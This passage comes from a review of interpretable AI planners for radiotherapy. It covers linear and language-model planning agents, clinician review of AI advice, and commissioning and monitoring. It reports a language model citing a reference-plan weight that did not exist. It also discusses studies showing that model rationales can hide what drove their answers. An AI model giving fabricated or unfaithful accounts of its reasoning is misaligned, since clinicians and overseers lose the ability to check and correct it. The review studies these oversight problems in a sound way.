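where r is the reward and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the next action. The program then changes each weight of the chosen action by δ times the gap times a small learning rate. Suppose the first action in the example had a predicted value of 1.4 but the reward and the discounted next value add up to 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, its target weight rises from 0.5 to 0.504 and its stomach weight goes from −0.4 to −0.402. A developer can follow every such change.

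The researchers turned 16 training patients into 48 cases by adding two versions of each, one with the boost target shrunk by 2 mm and one with it enlarged by 2 mm. The program planned each case 20 times with 15 actions per plan, for a total of 14,400 actions. Training took five days on one workstation running Eclipse.

### Good plans, with an incomplete score

Zhang and colleagues tested the planner on 24 other patients. Its plans met all the clinical constraints and took 7.3 minutes each on average, compared with one to two hours for manual planning.

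| Average over 24 patients | Planner | Clinical plans |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 25 Gy target | 98.5% (standard deviation 1.4) | 99.8% (0.2) |
| Coverage of the 33 Gy target | 94.6% (4.8) | 94.7% (1.2) |
| Machine output, in monitor units | 1,995 | 1,742 |

Average coverage of the boost target was almost the same, but coverage varied much more between the planner's plans. The researchers write that it varied less, but their figures show the opposite. The higher machine output indicates slightly more complex plans.

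The planner also tended to "over cover" the primary target, spreading the 25 Gy dose into tissue outside it. Zhang and colleagues think this probably happened because the score did not explicitly penalise dose spilling into regions that were not organs at risk. The planner's weights could therefore be perfectly readable and still produce this defect, so a reviewer would have to find the omission in the score or see the spill on the dose map.

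The weights make the planner's strategy easy to inspect. When both the boost target's coverage and the stomach's limit are compromised, the weights give a higher value to adding a minimum dose for the part of the target that avoids the stomach than to adding one for the whole target, which is often ineffective. Zhang and colleagues found these preferences consistent with their own planning experience, but they did not ask independent planners to judge the table.

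They also trained the planner a second time, and the weights differed by 2.5% on average. Such a small difference is encouraging because training includes many random actions. It is also easier to interpret than a difference between neural networks, which can behave alike even when their weights are quite different. But two runs are a small sample, and the average could be small even if one weight that decides between two actions changed a lot.

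### What a weighted sum cannot express

The formula has no threshold at a clinical limit. If the gaps enter it as plain differences, a stomach 10 Gy below its limit affects the choice ten times as much as one 1 Gy below, although neither needs protection. Doubling all the gaps also doubles all the action values, so the planner takes the same action for a nearly finished plan as for a poor one whose gaps are in the same proportions.

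The formula also cannot give a combination of problems any effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. A human planner might use one remedy when only the target is short of dose, another when only the stomach is over its limit, and a third when both are true. A weighted sum can imitate this only if the separate effects happen to add up to the highest score for the right action. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form may be too inflexible for more complicated planning tasks, and that a neural network might be necessary for them, though it would be harder to interpret.

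### Structure, then setting, then direction

*Towards Interpretable Intelligent Automatic Treatment Planning in Radiotherapy* (Shen, Chen and Jia, 2021) describes a planner that divides each decision among three neural networks. The first chooses a structure, such as the rectum, the second chooses one of that structure's settings, and the third chooses how to adjust it. Human planners' decision-making inspired this order. On 59 prostate test cases, the planner averaged 8.62 out of 9 in the group's in-house treatment planning system.

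Shen and colleagues then examined which situations led to which choices at each level. The planner tended to pick the structure that most needed attention and to adjust an appropriate setting in the direction that improved the plan. They report that these choices generally agreed with human experience, but give no rate of agreement in their conference abstract.

A log of the prostate agent's actions contains the same three facts as the visible sequence "rectum, dose threshold, lower", so the sequence explains less than it seems to. A reviewer can also calculate the probability of each stage for an agent that decides in one step. For example, if the prostate agent's six rectum actions have probabilities of 0.50, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, adding them up gives a probability of 0.70 that it adjusts the rectum. The reviewer can add up the actions' attribution maps in the same way.

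The first stage can even point to the wrong organ. When the prostate agent lowered the rectum's weight, the problem was usually too much dose in the target, and sometimes in the bladder as well. A hierarchical display of that step would begin with "rectum", which a reader could misread as meaning that the rectum needed attention.

Splitting the decision may still help training, and it gives developers smaller questions to study, such as whether the first network reliably chooses the structure with the largest violation. But each of the three choices comes from a neural network, so explaining it requires the same attribution or perturbation methods as before.

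### Planners that write down their reasons

A language model can read dose figures as text, propose new settings and give a reason for them in ordinary English. In *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration*, Maniscalco, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that these reasons let clinicians audit every decision, unlike the opaque policies of reinforcement learning. They list six earlier language-model planners, each tested on only one or two disease sites.

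SAGE, one of the simpler designs, runs on a hospital's own computers. In *Local large language model-guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning*, Nusrat, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the openly available model Llama 3.1 to adjust the priorities of a fixed set of objectives in the treatment planning system Eclipse. In each of ten rounds, the model receives the dose-volume figures, the criteria passed and failed, and the current priorities. It returns new priorities between 1 and 200, a rationale and a statement of its confidence. Software checks that the priorities are valid before passing them to Eclipse.

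The researchers compared four versions with the clinical plans of 17 prostate patients. All the plans from the most elaborate version met the study's definition of clinically acceptable, which allowed a plan to miss a limit if the patient's clinical plan had missed it too. These plans exposed less of the penile bulb to doses above 22 Gy than the clinical plans did (39.9% on average, compared with 44.8%), but more of the rectum to at least 20 Gy (72.0%, compared with 63.2%).

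SAGE's rationale is weak evidence of how it plans. The prompt already instructs the model to secure target coverage before sparing organs, so a rationale that gives the same order may only repeat the prompt. The required output also lists the new priorities before the rationale. Language models write from beginning to end, so if SAGE follows that order, it sets the priorities before it writes the rationale.

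Maniscalco and colleagues avoid this second problem. Their platform consists of seven agents built on GPT-5.2. The agent that proposes changes has to write the expected effect and possible trade-offs before any commands, and give a reason for each command. Another agent can reject the proposal, for example if it would remove the target's coverage objective, and a third compares each command with its reason before executing it.

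They tested the platform on 60 brain, lung and prostate cases, with five rounds of planning per case. Its plans met 89.8% of the dose criteria, compared with 85.2% for the clinical plans. The 89.8% uses the best of the five rounds for each case, and the average after the fifth round was 86.0%. The whole advantage came from IMRT (94.1% against 84.3%), since the VMAT plans did about as well as the clinical ones.

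The platform took 63.5 actions per case on average, so auditing every decision would mean reading more than 60 reasons for one patient. No clinician tried this in the study, because all 60 cases ran without human involvement.

### Reasons that a reviewer can check

*An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System* (Wang, Xiao and Chang, 2026) describes a system that plans proton therapy for head-and-neck cancer and requires its language model to support its advice with earlier plans for the same patient. A reinforcement-learning agent first makes five plans, and a physician can then request a change in ordinary language. The language model, Qwen3-14B, looks up the settings and doses of the current plan, chooses another of the plans as a reference, and proposes new settings for the user to confirm.

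Before additional training, the model sometimes cited evidence that did not exist. It once wrote that the reference plan had spared the left optic nerve by raising a weight to 2.0. The weight in that plan was 1.0, and the difference was a much stricter dose limit of 26.46 Gy instead of 54 Gy. The model recommended the higher weight, which lowered the nerve's near-maximum dose only from 54.58 to 54.43 Gy.

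The researchers then trained the model on 42 examples, which a GPT model had drafted and they had corrected. The trained model cited the reference plan correctly and proposed both a higher weight and a dose limit of 48.492 Gy, after which the nerve received 49.06 Gy. When asked to spare another patient's right parotid gland, it reduced the gland's mean dose from 28.8 to 21.08 Gy, while the untrained model reduced it to 26.01 Gy.

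A model that gave better reasons did not always respond better to the request. In one of the eight test cases, the instruction was to restore coverage of a badly underdosed target, and it allowed the limits for organs to be relaxed. The untrained model's changes raised the share of the target at full dose from 79.86% to 82.29%, while the trained model's changes raised it only to 80.01%. Eight instructions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

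The optic nerve example shows the main advantage of this design, which is that the agent's reasons can be checked. A reason that cites a weight of 2.0 in a named plan is easy to check, and software could do it automatically, whereas "to improve sparing" is too vague to be wrong. Maniscalco and colleagues similarly ask for the expected effect of each change, which a reviewer could compare with the next dose calculation, but they don't report how often those expectations were correct.

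### Did the stated reason determine the change?

A correct reason can still be unfaithful. The model might choose its usual setting and then cite a true fact that happens to support it. Nusrat and colleagues, Maniscalco and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues did not test for this. The check in Maniscalco and colleagues' platform can catch a command that contradicts its reason, such as one that lowers an organ's priority when the stated reason is to protect it, but it would not catch a reason invented to fit the command.

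The model in the proton study first learned to imitate corrected examples, then received rewards according to how closely its proposed changes matched a reference answer. This training encourages good changes and reasons written in an approved form, but it gives the model no direct incentive to make those reasons reflect how it chose the changes.

Experiments outside radiotherapy show that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, rearranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models hints. When a hint changed the answer,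 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and older models than the newest planners use, so the rates may not apply to planning.

The closest evidence from radiotherapy concerns a planner that gives no reasons for its decisions. In *RadOncGym*, Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol tune 12 objective weights for 60 head-and-neck patients, each with ten different predicted doses to aim for. The model could try up to 16 sets of weights, getting a fast estimate of the result each time, and could use at most three full plan calculations. It reduced the average violation of the clinical criteria by 0.613 Gy compared with leaving all the weights at 1, while the best conventional search method reduced it by 0.228 Gy under the same limits.

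In a control experiment, the researchers withheld the dose-volume curves and the results for individual criteria. The model received only one overall number after each attempt and could no longer choose when to run the full calculations. The improvement was still 0.590 Gy, so the model evidently needed very little of the detailed feedback to do well. It also made similar changes for most patients, raising the weight of the highest-dose target in 96.2% of the 600 cases and lowering the brainstem's weight in 88.3%.

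If such a planner had written that it raised the target's weight because of a dip in the dose-volume curve, the dip might have been real without affecting the choice. The control doesn't prove this for any single decision, because average results can stay the same while individual choices change. But it suggests that a reviewer should not assume a planner depends on the figures it cites.

Miao and colleagues also found little benefit from having a second model call criticise the planner's proposals. The improvement was 0.613 Gy with the critic and 0.610 Gy without it. Written criticism, like a written rationale, can therefore make a system look more careful without measurably changing its plans.

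A researcher could easily test whether the stated calculation determines the model's proposal. In the proton study, the trained model's output gave the new limit for the left optic nerve as 80% of the current limit of 54 Gy plus 20% of the reference limit of 26.46 Gy, or about 48.5 Gy. The researcher could change the stored reference limit to 36.46 Gy and run the model again. If the model uses the stated calculation, the new limit should be 50.492 Gy. A limit that stayed near 48.5 Gy would show that the calculation did not determine the proposal. The researcher would need several runs with each reference limit, because language models' output is often partly random. Nusrat and colleagues ran SAGE only once per patient and version, so its normal variation is unknown.

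Another option is to give the language model a smaller job. In *Human-like AI-based auto-field-in-field whole-brain radiotherapy treatment planning* (Jafar, Qin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o only turns a physician's spoken comments into a short structured request, such as better target coverage, and a search program looks for settings that satisfy it. The physician can compare the request with what they said, so nobody has to trust the model's account of its own reasoning. A separate network predicts the initial settings. Jafar and colleagues use integrated gradients to show which anatomical measurements influenced its predictions, but they state that this does not explain the network's internal decision process.

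### Should a readable model be the default?

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because it would then reproduce the original model and make the original unnecessary. She also disputes the common belief that accuracy requires complexity, since simple models often do as well when the inputs are well-chosen, meaningful quantities. Developers of high-stakes systems should therefore try to build a readable model before they try to explain a black box.

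Nusrat and colleagues cite Rudin's paper when they call earlier planning systems black boxes, but their own system, SAGE, runs on a model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They write that using an openly available model improves transparency. A hospital can inspect such a model and keep a fixed copy of it, but a person can't read billions of parameters the way they can read 19 rows of weights.

| Design | What a reviewer can read | What it takes to predict the next action |
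|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The value of every action and how each gap contributes to it | Arithmetic |
| Three networks in sequence | The structure, setting and direction chosen | Running the networks |
| Language model | A reason, sometimes with cited evidence or an expected effect | Running the model, perhaps several times |

The pancreas planner is good evidence for Rudin's position. It met every clinical constraint for 24 patients at a site where planning is difficult, and its creators could check its strategy directly. Much of this depended on experts choosing the right gaps and actions beforehand, which may be much harder at other sites.

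Head-and-neck cancer is the obvious test because it involves several targets and many nearby organs. A linear planner with 19 actions and a gap for each of the 21 criteria that Gao and colleagues' agent uses would have 399 weights, which a patient reviewer could still read. If its designers added a term for every pair of gaps, so that the planner could respond differently to combinations of problems, it would have 4,389 weights. Each weight would still have a definite meaning, but few people could work out the overall strategy from them.

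Adding weights to the model would not supply information that the features leave out. Maniscalco and colleagues criticise knowledge-based planning because its hand-made features reduce three-dimensional anatomy to summaries of one organ and the target at a time. Two patients may have the same overlap between a parotid gland and the target, but in one, the only beam path that spares the gland might pass through the spinal cord. Designers could add a feature for this only if they knew that it mattered. Jafar and colleagues needed only ten geometric features for whole-brain planning, and they chose such features partly because the anatomy there is relatively simple.

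These studies don't show that a readable planner would fail for head-and-neck cancer, because none of them compares a linear planner with a neural network or a language model on the same patients with that cancer. The results from *RadOncGym* give some reason for optimism. If a model can achieve most of its improvement by raising and lowering the same weights for nearly every patient, a short list of written rules might achieve much of it too. *RadOncGym*'s public code would make this fairly easy to test.

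Rudin's default seems right for prostate and pancreatic cancer. A developer who proposes a neural network or a language model should first train a readable planner on the same patients, then show that the less readable one produces better plans by a clinically meaningful margin. The same comparison is worth making for head-and-neck cancer, but the readable planner may well produce worse plans there.

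## Do explanations help people catch unsafe plans, and what else must be tested?

Doctors in experiments reject most dangerous advice from AI systems, but explanations have not clearly helped them do so. Abrar and colleagues suggest, as future work, an interface that shows attribution heatmaps while the prostate agent works, so that a planner can step in when a decision looks unreasonable. The experiments with doctors did not use these heatmaps, and Abrar and colleagues did not test whether people would intervene at the right moments.

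### What would a planner do with a heatmap?

Suppose the agent lowers the rectum's weight at step 7. A planner might object, because this gives a healthy organ less priority. The heatmap could attribute the change to a hot spot in the target and a bladder close to its limits, and the planner could reasonably let the agent continue. This example is probably the strongest case for the proposal, because a planner who always blocked this adjustment would often make the plan worse.

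But the heatmap could look just as reassuring when the adjustment fails to reduce both violations, which happened in about 22% of the cases measured for Agent_16. A planner would see the failure in the next dose calculation, with or without a heatmap.

Intervening partway through a planning run also improves safety less than it seems to, because the patient never receives an intermediate plan. A bad adjustment at step 7 can harm the patient only if it still affects the final plan, which a person has to review anyway. Heatmaps might save time by helping people notice early that a run is going wrong. To show that heatmaps also improve safety, researchers would have to find that reviewers reject more unsafe final plans with them than without them, and don't reject many more good ones.

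### Explained advice in intensive care

The experiments closest to this question in method concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they often disagree about the doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose both doses for 16 patients described on a computer. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, advice from a reinforcement-learning system called the AI Clinician, or such advice with a list of the inputs that had influenced it most.

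| What the doctors saw | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to the doses doctors chose without advice. The AI advice had a significant effect, but adding an explanation did not increase it. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 on a 1-to-5 scale, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Several said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible.

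This result is less damaging to explanations than it may seem, because a good explanation should make doctors follow sound advice more and unsound advice less, and these two effects could cancel in an average. The experiment included no deliberately unsafe advice, which would have separated them. Nagendran and colleagues cite discouraging results from studies that did use wrong advice. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with a wrong answer to a dermatology problem. In another, explanations did not protect doctors from intentionally poor recommendations on psychiatric drugs.

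The same research group later tested unsafe advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher acting as the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and chose doses before and after seeing the AI system's advice. For two of the six, the advice was an extreme overdose or underdose. The researchers had made up all the advice, but they told the doctors that the system had done well on data from past patients.

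Four explanations appeared beside each recommendation:

- how much higher its action value was than those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important inputs
- the three most influential training examples

The doctors then said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the advice. They would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts cases where doctors did not stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion. A senior doctor would probably have rejected the advice, but the experiment did not include that step.

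The 29% false-alarm rate matters because most of a planning agent's plans are likely to be safe. If 10 of 1,000 plans were unsafe and reviewers stopped plans at these rates, they would stop about 8 unsafe plans and 287 safe ones. Reviewers who rarely met an unsafe plan would probably grow less suspicious, which would reduce false alarms but might also let more unsafe plans through.

Because every doctor saw the explanations, the experiment can't show whether they contributed to the 83%. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, looked for indirect evidence in the gaze of 19 of these doctors. The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, and the difference was not significant.

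The data are too weak to settle whether the researchers are right that explanations "did not appear to 'rescue' decision-makers". The increase from 75 to 94 is about 25%, and the researchers calculated that their sample was too small to detect a significant difference in attention to the explanations. Doctors can also look at an explanation without using it. It is clearer that the doctors rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings for each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. A survey in which planners say they like heatmaps would therefore be poor evidence that heatmaps work.

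These results apply only partly to plan review. Like the prostate agent, the AI Clinician learned by reinforcement and recommends treatment where there is no agreed right answer. But a fault in a radiotherapy plan may occupy a few cubic centimetres of a dose map, so it may be harder to spot than an extreme dose of a familiar drug, which is visible in a single number. The doctors in the simulated ward had also committed to a dose before they saw the advice, so they could compare the two. A planner watching the agent would usually have no alternative plan in mind.

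### Explanations of a biased model

A larger experiment compared wrong advice with and without explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 US clinicians to see AI predictions either alone or with image-based explanations. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

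| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points according to the paper's unrounded figures (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have made matters slightly worse or recovered more than half the loss. The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that explanations don't recover the whole loss, but they could still recover a useful part of it.

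The result is worrying because the clues were plain. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A heatmap over dose-volume curves would rarely give such an obvious warning, because the target, bladder and rectum curves are all relevant to every adjustment. A planner would have to notice that the agent gave one of them too much influence. Planners read these curves every day, which might help them, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

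A small study of specialists found no clear benefit from explanations either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. The heatmap method, SmoothGrad, uses a network's gradients, as integrated gradients does.

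The same review reports a more favourable result for counterfactual explanations. Among 118 participants, they led to better understanding, trust and satisfaction than two other kinds of explanation. The participants were not experts, though, and more trust is a benefit only when the system is trustworthy.

### AI advice on radiotherapy dose

The study closest to radiotherapy planning is *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025). It asked radiation oncologists and residents to choose a new dose per session for patients partway through treatment. The cases came from hospital records. The clinicians first saw the plan, with its dose map, dose-volume curves and scans, and chose a dose. They then saw the recommendation of ARCliDS, a reinforcement-learning system, and chose again.

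Nine clinicians assessed eight lung cancer patients, and eight clinicians assessed nine liver cancer patients, which gave 72 decisions for each disease. After seeing the recommendations, they changed 57% of the lung decisions and 47% of the liver decisions. Clinicians tended to change their decisions more when the recommendation was further from their first choice, and they nearly always moved towards the recommendation.

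The main graph in ARCliDS plotted the predicted chance of controlling the tumour against the predicted chance of complications for the whole range of possible doses. Other graphs showed the model's uncertainty and how the patient compared with others, but none showed attributions. Some clinicians used the outcome graph to pick their own dose instead of following the recommendation. A planner could use a forecast of the next dose-volume curves in the same way, but not an attribution heatmap, because it doesn't show alternatives to choose from.

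One evaluator changed decisions for liver patients but not for lung patients, explaining that several major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer. This seems a sensible way to use advice, and it depended on knowledge from outside the system rather than on any graph.

The study is much weaker as evidence that the advice made decisions better or safer. Nobody knows what the right dose was for these patients. The researchers combined the two chances, which ARCliDS itself had predicted, into one score from 0 to 1. For the lung patients, the average score rose by 0.0011 and the median fell by the same amount. The evaluators agreed with one another more after seeing the advice, but they would also have agreed more if they had all moved towards a bad recommendation. Every recommendation came with the graphs, so the separate effect of the graphs is unknown.

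### Approval when a real patient is waiting

Clinicians can accept automated plans without any explanation of the algorithm. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, compared plans from a machine-learning system with human plans for 100 prostate cancer patients in Toronto. The system used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rather than reinforcement learning. Oncologists judged both plans without knowing which was which, and an explanation of the algorithm's choices would have identified the machine's plan.

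The first 50 patients had already received treatment, so their comparison was a simulation. The other 50 received the plan that the oncologist chose.

| | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plans judged acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plans chosen over human plans | 83% | 61% |

The share of acceptable plans stayed fairly stable, but the preference for machine plans fell by 22 percentage points. Distrust of machines probably does not explain the drop, unless the oncologists could guess which plan was the machine's. In *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a news release from the hospital group UHN, the physicist Thomas Purdie suggests that physicians may judge differently when they feel a patient's care is at stake. The two phases also involved different patients, although the groups were similar in demographics and disease.

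The hospital later used the system for most of its prostate patients. UHN reports that building the software took about six months and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. During that time the team continuously consulted oncologists and shared results on how well the machine plans matched clinical practice. This is one hospital's account of its own success, and two of the researchers receive royalties from a company in this field. It still suggests that clinicians can come to trust a planning system through its results.

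Breast cancer studies show how much acceptance of AI plans depends on the reviewer. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, radiation oncologists judged 90–95% of the AI plans acceptable, but two of them almost never preferred the AI plan to the manual one, while two others often did. In the study by Bakx and colleagues that Cardenas and colleagues debate, small edits raised the share of AI plans that met every goal from 74% to 86%, but dosimetrists also edited about a third of the plans that already met every goal. Harms lists that study among several in which physicians' preference for AI plans fell by a few percentage points between testing and clinical use.

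Acceptance is an unreliable measure of a plan's safety because a physician can reject a safe plan out of personal preference or accept one with an unnoticed fault. A trial of heatmaps on old cases might also overstate or understate how much heatmaps affect reviewers who are about to treat a patient.

### How many planted errors would reviewers catch?

To measure plan review directly, researchers can plant errors in some plans and count how many the reviewers find. A manufacturer that relies on human oversight, as EU law will require, ought to know this figure. The acceptance studies above can't supply it because they had no planted errors, and so no list of faults that reviewers should have found.

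To test the heatmap proposal, researchers could give planners a mixture of sound and faulty final plans under four conditions: the plan alone, the plan with a log of the agent's adjustments, the plan with the log and heatmaps, and the plan with the log and false heatmaps. The last condition would show whether planners read the heatmaps or are just reassured by having them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a version of this test for insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the contributions in their explanations so that each was matched to the wrong input, then gave the explanations to doctors without saying that they were faulty.

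The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of planted errors without heatmaps and 80% with them. Detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standards would take about 290 reviews of faulty plans in each condition, or roughly 30 planners reviewing ten faulty plans each. The trial would actually need more reviews than this, because reviews by the same planner are not independent. By comparison, the simulated-ward experiment had 76 unsafe trials in total.

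The result of a trial would depend largely on which errors it planted. Heatmaps might help people catch an agent that keeps adjusting the bladder dose while the rectum is over its limit, but they could not help with a rectum that was outlined wrongly. A trial that planted only the first kind of error would make heatmaps look far more useful than they would be in a clinic.

### Ranking the ways a plan can go wrong

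Failure mode and effects analysis helps a clinic decide which errors to look for. Task Group 100 of the AAPM, the medical physicists' association, set out how to apply it to radiotherapy. Staff map every step from the scan to the delivery of the beam and list what could go wrong at each. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for how likely it is, how severe its effects would be and how hard it would be to detect, and multiply the three scores. The scores below are invented.

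| Failure | Likelihood | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectum outline misses part of the organ | 4 | 7 | 7 | 196 |
| Plan overdoses the femoral heads, which the score omits | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Agent wastes steps on settings already at their limits | 8 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

The clinic would start with the rectum outline. If a second person checked every outline against the scan, the difficulty of detection might fall from 7 to 3 and the product from 196 to 84. Heatmaps would leave the product at 196. The clinic can do the same calculation for any proposed safeguard. To justify attribution, someone has to name a serious failure that heatmaps would make easier to detect.

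The scores are judgements, so two teams may well rank the same failures differently. The mapping is often more valuable than the scores. Cardenas and colleagues stress Task Group 100's point that many radiotherapy errors come from failures in the workflow rather than in a device. The prostate agent takes part in only one stage of that workflow. People or other software draw the organs before it starts, and other systems transfer and deliver the plan after it stops.

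### Testing the agent before its first patient

Commissioning is the testing a clinic does before it uses a system on patients. A random sample of past patients is not enough to commission a planning agent, because it can miss rare anatomy. Abrar and colleagues tested their agent on 80 patients in their first study. If 1 patient in 100 has a particular unusual anatomy, a random sample of 80 has a 45% chance of including nobody with it.

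The physicist therefore has to choose difficult cases deliberately. For prostate cancer, these might include patients with a hip prosthesis, a very full or nearly empty bladder, a rectum swollen with gas, or bowel close to the target. The clinic should run each case several times, because the agent samples its adjustments and may not repeat a good result. It should also decide beforehand what counts as a failure, so that nobody excuses a poor plan because the anatomy was hard.

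Some cases will show that the agent should not plan for certain patients. The agent can't exclude these patients itself, since it receives three curves and no picture of the anatomy. Separate software could check the scan and organ outlines before planning starts. It might send patients to a human planner if they have metal implants, for example, or if the rectum overlaps the target more than in any commissioning case.

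The clinic also has to test the agent with the treatment planning system it will use. Gao and colleagues found with head-and-neck cancer that training on one system may not be adequate for another.

### Checking the dose and the finished plan

The agent's dose-volume curves all come from the TPS's dose calculation. Suppose an error makes the system report doses to the rectum that are 5% too low. A voxel shown at 58 Gy actually receives about 61 Gy, so it is wrongly left out of the volume above 60 Gy. The agent and everyone who reviews the plan then work from a rectum curve that looks better than it should.

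An independent dose calculation can catch errors in the plan's calculated dose. A second program takes the machine settings from the finished plan, computes the dose with its own model of the beam, and flags differences larger than the clinic allows. The two programs must not share the faulty part, such as an incorrect table of beamlet doses, or they would compute the same wrong dose. The clinic can also deliver the plan to a phantom, an object fitted with detectors, and measure the dose. Neither test shows whether the plan is good, because a clinic can accurately calculate and deliver a badly chosen dose.

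Automated plan checks assess the quality of the plan. The simplest compare it with all the clinic's criteria, including those the agent's score omits. Others can use the dose map to find high doses outside the target, such as the dose spill that the pancreas planner's score did not penalise, or a hot spot on the urethra.

A more ambitious check predicts what dose the patient's anatomy should allow. Gronberg and colleagues, whose work Cardenas cites in the debate, used deep learning to do this. If the predicted dose to the rectum is well below the planned dose, the software can flag the plan even if it meets every limit. Their study also found that physicians often disagreed, which makes a standard check attractive. When three physicians looked for organs whose doses needed improvement, in 83% of cases only one of them had flagged the organ.

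That disagreement means that whether a plan is approved can depend on who reviews it, but it also leaves no agreed answer against which to validate the software. A predictor trained on ordinary patients may also fail on the same unusual anatomy as the agent. A warning from the predictor is a reason for a person to check the plan again, but the absence of a warning should not count as approval.

### Logs, retraining and monitoring

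When an agent produces a bad plan, the clinic needs to reconstruct how it did so. A log of every tuning step should contain the three curves, the nine settings, the 18 probabilities, the action the program drew from them and the 64 memory values. It also has to identify the versions of the agent and the TPS. A run of 20 steps produces fewer than 8,000 numerical values, or about 31 kilobytes, so storage is not a problem.

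The log would often be enough to diagnose the problem, because it would show whether the agent kept reversing its own changes, chose settings already at their limits or ran out of steps. If the cause was still unclear, a developer could calculate attributions from the stored values and test the resulting explanation by changing the curves. Attribution is more promising here than in a live display, because the developer has time and already knows that something went wrong.

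A retrained agent should be tested as a new agent. Agent_18 and Agent_16 came from the same training run and had almost equal average scores, yet Agent_18 missed the maximum in 18 of 195 runs and Agent_16 in only 4. With one run for each of the 39 patients instead of five, the expected numbers of misses would be about four and one, and a clinic could easily attribute that difference to chance. The clinic should therefore keep a fixed set of test cases, run each new version on them many times, and examine every patient whose plans became worse. It should repeat these tests after an update to the TPS, even if the agent hasn't changed.

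Once the system is in use, the clinic can keep monitoring it by tracking how often physicians reject the agent's plans, how much dosimetrists edit them, how many steps the agent takes and how often the automated checks flag a problem. If physicians normally reject 14% of plans, the probability of 13 or more rejections among the next 50 by chance is less than 2%, so a clinic that sees that many should investigate. The cause might be a new scanner, a change in how physicians draw the organs or a different mix of patients.

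A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the plans are good or that reviewers have stopped looking closely. To check whether reviewers are still catching errors, the clinic could occasionally put a plan with a known error into the review queue, with safeguards to ensure it never reaches a patient. Harms warns in the debate that staff who use automation find it easy to blame the algorithm for a mistake. Cardenas, who wants much less manual planning than Harms does, also makes monitoring a condition of automation, because automation without it "simply allows mistakes to propagate faster".

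### Which failures would attribution reveal?

A heatmap can faithfully explain an agent's response even when a wrong contour makes the plan dangerous. Suppose a patient's rectum has a volume of 60 cubic centimetres, of which 36 receive at least 75.5% of the prescribed dose. That is 60% of the rectum, which exceeds the 55% limit. If the contour leaves out 12 cubic centimetres next to the target, all of it in the high-dose region, the TPS calculates that 24 of 48 cubic centimetres receive at least that dose, so the rectum appears to pass at 50%. Nothing in the resulting dose-volume curve would lead the agent to protect the missing tissue, and the heatmap correctly shows how the agent responded to that wrong curve.

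Attribution cannot reveal a missing organ, a misplaced hot spot or a dose-calculation error, because the network never receives the information needed to detect them. Unfamiliar anatomy may produce unusual curves and therefore unusual attributions, but a reviewer would need to know what normal attributions look like, and unfamiliar anatomy can also produce ordinary curves. Attribution is most likely to reveal a problem when the curves are right and the agent responds to them badly, as in the last row of the table.

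| Failure | Would attribution reveal it? | Which check would? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong contour | No, because the curves come from the wrong outline | A second person compares the outlines with the scan |
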